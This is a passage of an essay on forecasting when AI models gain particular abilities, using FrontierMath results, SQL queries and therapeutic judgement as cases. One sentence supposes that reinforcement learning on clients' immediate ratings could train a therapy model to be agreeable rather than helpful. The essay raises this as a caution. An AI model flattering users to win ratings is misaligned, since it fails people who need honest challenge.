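Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* describes such a test. GPT-5 solved fewer than half of the problems at least once in 32 runs, and later runs were adding fewer new solutions. All the models together had solved 57% at least once, and Epoch AI guessed that this total would stay below 70% however many runs were added. Random slips could not explain the remaining failures, so the models seemed to lack something those problems required.

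That conclusion was less secure than it looked, because Epoch AI later had to correct or remove 128 of the 300 problems in the first three tiers. A model can't get credit for solving a problem whose official answer is wrong, so errors in the test probably caused some of the failures. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had scored 87% on the corrected version of those tiers, which suggests that the limits of one group of models are weak evidence of what the next can do.

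### How to forecast one ability

A forecast for a particular ability should start from that ability and not from the average loss. Five questions cover most of what matters:

1. How often does the ability help to predict the text in the training set? The count should be for the developer's actual mixture, not the web as a whole.
2. How many exposures does a model need? Since measured numbers vary so widely, a forecaster should try a range, perhaps from 100 to 10,000.
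3. How much can the model build from common skills, and does it have the time and tools to combine them?
4. Can a program check success quickly, and does the model already succeed sometimes?
5. Will anyone pay for examples of the ability or for a way to test it?

If one database query appears per million tokens, which is an assumption, a training set of 3 × 10¹³ tokens contains 30 million of them. An example is a request for every customer who bought something in March but not in April. At the top of the range, a model would need 10,000 examples, so the training set has 3,000 times as many as necessary. Most unusual queries combine common operations, so a model can build them from parts it knows. Reinforcement learning is also inexpensive, because a program can run each query on a sample database and compare the result with the correct one. Many businesses would pay for a model that can write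 these queries.

A forecaster could therefore have predicted years ago that models would learn this skill early and become reliable at it soon after developers began rewarding correct results. The remaining errors should come mainly from not knowing facts outside the query language, such as whether a particular company counts someone who returned every purchase as a customer.

A psychotherapist has to judge when to challenge a grieving client and when to keep listening. Nearly all therapy sessions are private, so they don't appear in public text. If a training set contained 1,000 full transcripts and this situation came up in one session out of 50, the model would get 20 examples, a fifth of the lowest number in the range.

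A developer who wanted 1,000 real examples would have to record 50,000 sessions, and every client would have to consent. At $100 an hour, the therapists' time alone would cost $5 million. Two actors could play the scene 1,000 times for about $200,000, assuming the same rate and an hour per scene. But the model would learn from invented reactions, and real clients might respond differently.

Transfer might help a good deal. Models have trained on textbooks, novels and many conversations about loss, and could probably handle much of an ordinary session. It is hard to test whether that is enough for this judgement, because the benefit to a client may take months to appear and may have other causes, and nobody can rerun the session with a different reply. Reinforcement learning based on clients' immediate ratings could teach a model to be agreeable instead.

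Health services might well pay for such a model, but funding wouldn't remove the delay or the need for consent. Forecasters should therefore expect convincing conversation well before there is good evidence of sound judgement, and should not extend a scaling curve to predict when that judgement will arrive. Trials that follow real clients for months would be the first reliable evidence for or against it.
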